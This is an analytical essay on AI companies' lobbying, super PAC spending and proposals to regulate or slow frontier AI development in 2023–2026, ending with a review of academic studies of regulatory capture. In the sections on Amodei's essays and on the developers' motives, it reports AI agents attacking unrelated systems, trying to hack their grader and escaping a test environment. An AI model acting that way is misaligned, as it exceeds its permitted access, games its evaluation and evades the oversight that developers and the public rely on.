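| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.26 | 0.21 | | |
| 2024 | 1.76 | 0.72 | | |
| 2025 | 2.99 | 3.13 | 4.9 | 26.29 |
| January to March 2026 | 1.02 | 1.56 | 1.3 | 7.1 |
| April to June 2026 | 1.20 | 1.97 | 1.25 | 5.99 |

OpenAI's yearly totals are the sums of the amounts in its quarterly filings, as collected by Ithildin, an anonymous tracking site. Anthropic's totals for 2024 and 2025 come from a similar list at Legilist. Its 2023 figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* and must consist of payments to outside firms, because Anthropic did not file its own reports until 2024.

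Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which uses Bloomberg's figures. But Meta also lobbies on privacy, encryption and children's online safety, so its total doesn't show how much it spent lobbying on AI. Anthropic's lobbying spending overtook Nvidia's in early 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined record of $3.17 million in the second quarter. These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic's lobbying spending in 2025 was about 0.06% of the $5 billion annualized revenue it had reached by the middle of that year.

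Spending by the wider industry has grown much more slowly. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports in *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) that 11 large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41 million in the first half of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier. According to the same report, six of the companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

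Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, had reported working on AI, and concluded that this surge had "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". The count includes people lobbying on data centres and self-driving cars, and doesn't separate those who want weaker rules from those who want stronger ones. Some of the heaviest spenders oppose the AI industry. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, as Bloomberg Government reported, and a songwriters' association paid its registered lobbyists more than Anthropic paid its own.

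### Why one total for autumn 2026 looks too high

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. It describes this as a 22% rise on the previous quarter, which would make the previous total

$7.5 million ÷ 1.22 ≈ $6.15 million

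But the second-quarter figures in the table add up to only $4.42 million for the same three companies.

The most likely reason is that POGO added reports from outside lobbying firms to the companies' own. According to Ithildin, including those reports raises OpenAI's total for 2023 to 2025 from $5.01 million to $6.95 million. Including them would also explain why the Washington Examiner put Anthropic's spending in the last two quarters of 2025 at $1.18 million and $1.1 million, when Anthropic reported $1.01 million and $840,000. Legis1 lists three outside firms that Anthropic uses, the largest of which had received $620,000 since March 2023.

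A company's own report is supposed to include what it pays outside firms, so adding the firms' reports counts some of the money twice. The growth rate is more reliable than the total if POGO counted both quarters the same way. If the companies' own figures also rose by 22%, they came to about $5.4 million. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter.

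### What the companies lobbied about

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter adds the Commerce Department and the Treasury to the bodies its lobbyists contacted. The list of subjects closely follows the company's troubles that year. It includes:

- military procurement, supply-chain risk and two Senate bills on military AI
- renewal of the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against the company
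- export controls and distillation, including the AI Overwatch Act and Biden's rescinded diffusion rule
- money for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science
- children's safety, health care, energy supply and the effect of AI on jobs

OpenAI lobbied on more commercial subjects, including copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia and AMD lobbied on export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By autumn the developers were also discussing antitrust law with officials, because some wanted permission to coordinate on safety.

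A company that lobbies for federal research money is seeking a subsidy, the simplest favour on Stigler's list. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute similarly told the Financial Times that the companies were lobbying as much for an industrial policy that supports them as against regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*. The weak-rules thesis covers only the lobbying against regulation.

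Anthropic also hired lobbyists for their access to government. Three of its seven lobbyists were new in the first quarter of 2026. One had been the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate, and another had worked at the Pentagon until January 2025 and for a Democratic congressman until January 2026. Those connections were probably less useful under Trump.

### Spending as a response to threats

Anthropic's lobbying spending rose 86% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. It rose again in the next quarter, when Lutnick restricted its models. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in both quarters and fared worse in both. The obvious explanation is that Anthropic lobbied more because it was in trouble, so comparing only spending and outcomes would make lobbying look harmful to the company doing it.

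The effect of Nvidia's lobbying is harder to judge. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that Nvidia's lobbying spending tripled to $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, the quarter in which Trump agreed to let it sell the H20 chip to China. The extra lobbying may have helped secure that decision, or Nvidia may have hired more people to work out the details after Huang had already secured it. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* suggests that Washington has rewarded big spenders, citing the relaxation of chip controls. Yet Nvidia, which gained most from that change, spent less than a fifth as much as Meta in 2025, and Meta failed to get the moratorium on state laws it had lobbied for.

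### Super PACs on both sides

Most of the money went into elections. Companies may not give directly to federal candidates, but they can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, committees that spend on elections independently of the candidates. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, put the industry's super PAC money for the midterms at more than $190 million.

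The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. It supports candidates of either party who prefer one national AI policy to differing state laws, and it attacks candidates it thinks would slow AI down. The Brockmans gave their own money, so the group is not strictly OpenAI's super PAC. They also gave $25 million to a committee supporting Trump.

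Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave the network's advocacy group, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in late July. The $40 million total is 11 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

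Meta promised "tens of millions of dollars" to two committees of its own, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, according to Issue One (2025). Both focus on state politics.

Ordinary corporate PACs are small by comparison. In April 2026 Anthropic formed one, AnthroPAC, which will give to candidates of both parties and collect at most $5,000 a year from each employee (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)). About 8,000 employees would have to give the maximum to match the company's two donations to Public First Action.

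Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The larger share does oppose strict rules, but Anthropic spent $40 million to elect supporters of binding rules. That spending is also evidence against the weak-rules thesis, at least for Anthropic.

Some members of Congress see the same $40 million as evidence for the barrier thesis. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), a New York Post story, reports that they suspect Anthropic of wanting to freeze out competitors. It quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, saying a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Whether regulation has that effect depends on its terms. The candidate who received the most prominent help from Anthropic's side was known for a law that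 exempts smaller developers from its main duties.

### The primary that Alex Bores lost

That candidate was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. He was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, and Leading the Future had named him as its first target in November 2025.

| | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Main AI group | Public First Action | Leading the Future |
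| Money behind it | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans and others |
| Scale | $10 million from groups affiliated with Anthropic, including $3 million from Public First Action | At least $10 million pledged, according to Bores |
| Result | Lost | Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won |

The first total is more reliable because it is a newspaper's account of what the groups spent. The second is a threatened amount that Bores himself publicised, and being the industry's target helped him raise money. If both totals are roughly right, neither side had a large advantage.

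Lasher also had the endorsement of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, for whom he had once worked. Leading the Future's advertisements put little emphasis on AI safety and instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use. Democrats who turned against him for that reason were not voting against the RAISE Act. The race shows that AI donors will spend millions to punish the sponsor of a state law, but it doesn't show that their money beat him, let alone that voters rejected his policy.

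### The November midterms

The Democrats' victory in both chambers is also weak evidence of what the money achieved. It was a defeat for the committee supporting Trump, but Leading the Future and Public First Action each backed candidates from both parties. A super PAC can also raise its success rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway.

The result shows that large donations could not guarantee the industry a friendly Congress, since Lori Trahan and other Democrats are already planning stricter AI bills. But a few well-funded Democrats could still defeat such a bill by opposing it, so the 2027 votes will be a better test of the industry's influence than the party totals.

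### What research says money can buy

Political scientists have found a weaker link between campaign contributions and votes in Congress than most people expect. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) reviewed about 40 studies of this link in *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* In about three cases out of four, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support for the donor's position. Legislators' parties, beliefs and constituents explained far more of their voting.

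The economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies don't spend much more on politics if money can reliably buy policy. The chips that Nvidia and AMD had permission to sell to China by May 2026 would be worth about $21 billion, well over a thousand times what the two companies spent on lobbying in 2025. Such a small lobbying budget seems unlikely to have secured that permission by itself. Huang's access to Trump and officials' own view of the rivalry with China probably mattered more.

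Other studies find that campaign contributions matter under certain conditions. *A Meta-Analysis of Campaign Contributions' Impact on Roll Call Voting* (Roscoe and Jenkins, 2005) combined earlier results and concluded that contributions affected about a third of votes. *PACs, Issue Context, and Congressional Decisionmaking* (Witko, 2006) found that contributions had an effect when an issue attracted little public attention and did not divide legislators by ideology.

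The preemption fight fits this pattern, since the moratorium on state AI laws attracted wide public attention and failed despite the companies' lobbying. Few voters follow the wording of a chip-licensing rule or notice when lawmakers drop an audit requirement from a state bill. If money has influenced AI policy, one would expect to find its influence in such details. However, both studies cover votes in Congress, so they only indirectly support suspicions about agencies.

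The evidence on access is stronger, because it comes from an experiment. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) describe working with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. They randomly chose which offices would learn that the attendees were campaign donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew this. The result supports what Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune (2026), that companies spend in Washington to buy access and influence, though the experiment tested only access.

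*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues and found that the better-funded side often lost. This was partly because wealthy groups tended to be on both sides, as they were in Bores's race, and partly because people defending existing policy usually won. Federal law has few binding rules on frontier models, so a developer that wants none only has to prevent change, while Anthropic has to get a bill through both chambers and past the president. Most proposed laws fail anyway, so the absence of a federal safety law is weak evidence that lobbyists blocked one.

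Lobbying can be worthwhile even if it seldom changes the outcome. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2016) estimated that lobbying spending had a very small effect on an energy bill's chance of passing, but that companies earned an average return of more than 130% because so much money depended on the bills. By the same logic, spending $2 million a quarter on lobbying would make sense for Anthropic even if it made another order like Lutnick's only slightly less likely.

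Studies that compare donations with votes can also miss threats. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, Chamon and Kaplan (2013) argue that an interest group can influence a legislator by being ready to fund an opponent. If the legislator gives way, the group doesn't have to spend the money, and there is no record of its influence. Leading the Future may have attacked Bores so early and so publicly to make its threats believable. Legislators who then decided against sponsoring an AI bill would have no reason to say so. Trahan and other Democrats still announced AI bills after the midterms, but House members would not face voters again for two years.

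## September to December 2026: developers ask for limits on themselves

On Saturday 12 September 2026, seven weeks before the midterm elections, the heads of four rival developers said publicly that AI development should slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction that evening. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports that late that night David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

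### Amodei's case for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he feared could outpace people's ability to control it. The second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Nobody was hurt, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

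He thought the pause that researchers had called for in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He now proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
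2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to make those rivals take it too. The other three companies promised much less that day. Musk and Hassabis approved of the idea, though Hassabis said the details needed work. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

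Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that the industry should not police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. This is a good objection to letting developers decide how fast they advance, but it applies less to outside evaluators, especially if a law determines what those evaluators may see.

Amodei also accepted that American developers could not slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones. That gave him another reason to want strict chip controls, since a longer lead would allow a longer slowdown.

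### Why rivals may need permission to slow down

Antitrust lawyers will see an agreement between competitors to slow down as an agreement to limit output. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually condemn limits on output without asking whether the purpose was good. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Sharing the results of safety tests carries less legal risk, because courts weigh its benefits against any harm to competition.

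Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may discourage even cooperation that would clearly benefit the public. One Lawfare article treats a coordinated pause as the hardest case and quotes a leading developer's statement that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Another discusses safe harbours, which would protect responsible cooperation from prosecution.

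Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. He was right about much of that work, since a company can hire evaluators, protect its models or delay a release without asking its rivals. But an agreed limit on the pace of development does involve rivals, and a waiver that covered only talks would probably not permit it.

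On 18 September, paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's xAI. They alleged that the executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an Associated Press report. To win, they will need evidence that the companies made a deal, beyond posts approving of a competitor's essay.

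Antitrust law also generally allows companies to ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. The Supreme Court established this in a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers. Developers who want a common slowdown therefore have a good legal reason to seek it from Congress. Critics can reasonably call that lobbying, but a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would have to do the same.

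A broad waiver would be a valuable favour to the developers. Each pays for ever larger training runs partly because its rivals do, so an agreed slowdown could save them all money while they kept selling their existing models. The barrier thesis does not cover this, since the leading developers would gain from competing less with each other even if no small firm suffered. Guidance from regulators on which safety talks are lawful would meet much of the need Amodei described, with less risk of a cartel.

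### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
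2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. The signatories agreed that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. In their 2023 commitments to President Biden, companies also promised outside testing and faced no penalty for failing to do it.

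Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies had reason to want a voluntary agreement, because members of Congress had been begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so they could act on AI. Berkowitz had also suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

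The weak-rules thesis predicts this kind of promise. But Trump had resisted new safety rules for most of his term, so he might well have offered a voluntary accord whatever the companies wanted. At least one signatory also kept asking for a law. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but a president's approval does not exempt such meetings from antitrust law, so the accord did not solve Amodei's legal problem.

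In October the government announced a federal task force, but by early December nothing enforceable had come of it or of the accord.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had also drafted a federal bill, which became public that autumn. It contained a clause overriding state laws and set the threshold for catastrophic harm at 50 deaths. California's SB 53 similarly defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Such thresholds are high; the Hugging Face incident, one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, would not have come near 50 deaths.

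The preemption clause is the most awkward fact for Anthropic in these months. Amodei had campaigned against the moratorium on state laws in 2025, and Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but the company now proposed limits on what states could do. Federal duties might have made up for the loss, but Anthropic would have been asking California and New York to give up enacted laws in return for duties that Congress had not yet passed.

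Amodei then partly retreated. On 30 November he wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). He also opposed letting companies use compliance with the law as a defense against lawsuits. In early December, replying on X to an advocate of AI safeguards, he conceded that Anthropic should not have presented the draft as if it were a complete bill and that the preemption clause was too broad (凤凰网科技, a Chinese news site, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*, 2026). He denied that the company had given up on stricter regulation.

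The words "in most areas" still allow some preemption, but this is a clear case of criticism leading a developer to support stronger state powers. Congress had not adopted the clause.

### The proposals of 30 November

On the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way of pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The government could also block a model's training or release. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, quote Amodei's reason for wanting a law: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it".

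Altman and Brockman published an OpenAI memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They defended competition as a protection against concentrated power but asked for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

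OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*₁ to the first correct token, *p*₂ to the next, and so on for *N* tokens, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*], with *n* = *N*

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. A lower score means better prediction, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity. The score takes little computing power to calculate, but it depends on the text testers choose and on how a model divides that text into tokens. Two models with the same score could also differ greatly in how well they hack. Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, which perplexity does not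 measure.

They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

| | White House accord | Amodei's outline | OpenAI founders' memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Voluntary promise | Federal law | Limits shared by developers |
| Outside checks | Auditor or evaluator | Audits and embedded evaluators | Proof of safeguards, with no checker named |
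| Limit on progress | None | Wait of 60 to 90 days | Cap on capability, with no figure |
| Power to stop a model | None | Government | None named |

Only Amodei's outline would let someone outside the industry stop a developer. It also reverses Anthropic's position from 2024, when the company asked California not to enforce SB 1047 before any harm occurred.

### Sacks's objection about fixed costs

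Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture. He wrote that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses were building, according to VandeHei and Allen.

He would be right if the law covered those models. An insurer might adapt a small model to read claims, and it could not keep a team of outside evaluators in its office for that. But suppose that it spends $50,000 on computing. At the prices assumed earlier for Biden's order, that buys

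($50,000 ÷ $2) × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 3.6 × 10²² operations

which is about one 2,800th of the 10²⁶ operations at which SB 53 begins to apply. Amodei described his plan as frontier legislation, and a post written on Anthropic's behalf, preserved by The Code, gives the company's preference as slowing the very best models without constraining developers who are catching up. The post overstates its case in claiming that SB 53 completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue, since they can still owe release and incident reports.

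Sacks's objection is stronger for custom models built on very large open-weight models. If a law counted the original model's training compute toward the new model's total, the insurer's model could exceed 10²⁶ operations even though the insurer had paid for almost none of them. A federal bill would need something like SB 1047's $10 million threshold for modified models, and Amodei's five principles do not settle how Congress would write it.

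Open-weight developers at the frontier have more to fear from the power to block releases. The Washington Examiner listed restrictions on open-source models first in its account of Amodei's plans. Nobody can recall an open model after release, so officials would have more reason to block one than to block an equally capable closed model. Blocking an open model would protect the public if the model was dangerous, and it would also protect Anthropic from a free competitor.

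However, the waiting period works against the leading developers. If a company finishes a new model every 180 days, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it from using its best model for research for a third to a half of that time. The company with the best model would lose the most, and an exempt rival a few months behind could catch up. A developer seeking a barrier to entry would be unlikely to choose this rule.

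Generous exemptions also have a drawback. Safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, and a law would do less about that danger the more fully Congress answered Sacks's complaint.

### Carney's argument about who conceived the rules

The conservative columnist Timothy Carney (2026) argued on 21 September, in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, that "capture" was the wrong word because the companies had fathered the regulations and already had "custody" of them. He called the result "regulatory robbery".

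Stigler wrote of industries acquiring regulation, which covers rules that they ask for from the start. His account can therefore apply here, although the word "capture" suggests a regulator that once worked for the public and then changed sides, and no federal regulator of frontier models existed. Carpenter and Moss would also ask what the rules did, since a rule that a company wrote can still benefit the public.

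Carney's claim about who originated the proposals is also doubtful. Legislators in California and New York had already proposed independent audits and a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Anthropic had resisted parts of both states' bills and helped to weaken these ideas before Amodei proposed audits and a power to block models in November 2026. The idea of embedded supervisors came from banking.

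The White House accord came eight days after Carney's column and was a better example for his argument. Under it, the companies run their own controls and meet to write their own standards. But those standards are not binding, so they could not force a start-up to spend anything.

### Evidence that the developers meant it

Sacks's dare in September was a useful test of the developers' motives, because a company that only wants to burden its rivals has no reason to slow down by itself. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s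 next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

The two companies therefore did part of what Sacks had demanded, and he repeated the charge anyway.

The companies made smaller sacrifices than the ones they proposed. Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, which is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait it wanted Congress to impose. The difference is defensible, since a company that waited 90 days alone might just lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, so the delay did not immediately hurt its investors.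 OpenAI postponed its public share offering but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Outsiders can't tell how soon either company's next model would have been ready without the delay.

Employees' fears are better evidence, because staff often own shares and have no obvious reason to invent a danger in private. In late November Axios reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Axios's sources were unnamed, but VandeHei and Allen found that Amodei had confirmed some of the reporting in his essay. Staff had also spoken openly in July, when 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other developers made an appeal that Constantin lists among the earlier calls for restraint.

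The dangers were also less hypothetical than when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems without permission. These incidents make it hard to believe executives invented the problem, but they don't show the companies had been careful. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Mowshowitz, who wants stricter regulation, thinks Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that its lead pushes other developers to go faster.

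### Eleven weeks without a law

By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws, no real enforcement". Axios had reported in October, in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that officials had become irritated with the companies. The companies were releasing new products while asking the government to restrain them. For example, OpenAI introduced a new personal assistant the day Brockman signed the accord.

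The developers' failure to get a law weakens the idea that they can get whatever regulation they request. It is weaker evidence about what they wanted, because they risk little by asking for a strict law that the president is likely to veto. With Democrats due to take control of Congress in January, Amodei said that he would work for binding state and federal rules, and that it would soon be clear that Anthropic supports what it has said it will support.

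## 2024 to 2026: academic studies and critiques of industry influence

Most of what the public knows about these contests comes from journalists, court records and the companies. Since 2024 academics have also studied the AI industry's influence on policy, by interviewing experts, coding news articles and counting the sources that companies cite to regulators. Other scholars have argued that the idea of AI safety serves the industry, though they disagree about whether this idea leads to too much regulation or too little.

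### Interviews with policy experts in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked which policies would amount to capture, who was seeking them and by what means. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American academics and think-tank staff, but also with a current and a former congressional staffer and four people from European and British organisations. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each person a table of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

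| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding, jobs and computing power for researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' regard for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
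| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Election money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Burying officials in material | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |

Interviewees said that companies set the agenda, for example, by telling policymakers that regulation would make America lose its race with China. Some worried that developers' own safety frameworks would set the agenda for legislation. California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish such frameworks. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know more about them than officials do. Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had joined Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's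 first forum on AI.

Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, duties placed on businesses that use a model instead of on its developer, and reliance on self-regulation. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors. One, an economist, thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant in a market where training a single model could cost a billion dollars. Another thought developers were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not managed to commercialise their products, a reason that no longer holds. But the former staffer described a version of the barrier thesis, in which large companies turn their existing practices into law so that rivals have to match them.

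Most of the experts in the study did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had. Critics who cite the study for its list of channels of industry influence often leave this out.

The counts record expert opinion in early 2024, before the fight over SB 1047, the campaign for preemption and the AI super PACs. They don't measure how strong each channel was. Interviewees who saw the table of tactics may have named more of them than they would have unprompted, and in such a small field several may have relied on the same news stories. The study also covered only corporate influence, so it left out the kind of influence that RAND had on Biden's executive order. Its lead author was a fellow at RAND, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work.

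No interviewee thought that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak found that bank regulators identified with banks. That is some evidence against cultural capture, but the interviews were not about the defence and intelligence agencies, where one would most expect it.

### A count of capture in 100 news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, set out to catalogue the tactics that enable capture. A group of seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports, and the researchers combined the notes with earlier work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries. Their taxonomy has 27 mechanisms in five categories:

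- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and political contributions
- conflicting involvement, such as revolving doors and officials who own shares in companies they regulate
- market influence, such as setting standards through an industry consortium
- elusion of law, such as ignoring or misinterpreting existing laws and retaliating against whistleblowers
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as funding research, exaggerating what AI can do and playing down its risks

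The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection they had built up during their discussions. To find the other 75, they searched for news published around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025, which returned 24,629 results. They kept Reuters articles with relevant words in the title, chose 181 that looked relevant and credible, and sampled 75. Two people coded each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion.

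Researchers found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in a set of articles. Influence on knowledge and debate was the most common category, followed by elusion of law. Companies were described as disregarding existing laws in 17% of the articles and misinterpreting them in 14%. These were mostly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

In 49 articles, the coders also found a narrative that they judged to rationalise capture. The most common narratives were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of all articles) and that it is red tape (15%), followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness (12%). The coders did not assess whether these arguments were true. For example, they counted complaints about inconsistent rules as a narrative, but CSIS found that US states' AI bills do differ in their definitions and scope.

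The choice of articles had a large effect on the results, as a comparison of the two sets shows.

| | Researchers' own collection | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with no capture | None possible | 11 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with a revolving door | 24% | 5% |

The researchers had deliberately filled their own collection with articles about capture, so those 25 articles could not have produced a negative result. Lobbying appears in 12 of the 100 articles. If the researchers had taken 50 articles from each set and found the same rates, lobbying would have appeared in about 21. The count cannot show how common capture is, because it depends on how the researchers chose the articles.

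The Reuters sample is better, and 64 of its 75 articles still contained at least one mechanism. But the researchers selected those articles too, by searching titles for terms that included "antitrust" and the beginning of "regulation". This makes it less surprising that they found so many disputes about antitrust law.

A larger problem is that a company exaggerating its product or ignoring a copyright law counts toward the 249 instances even if no public rule changes. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study is descriptive and does not measure the extent of capture, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. The count doesn't justify that conclusion, though the taxonomy is still useful as a checklist for investigators.

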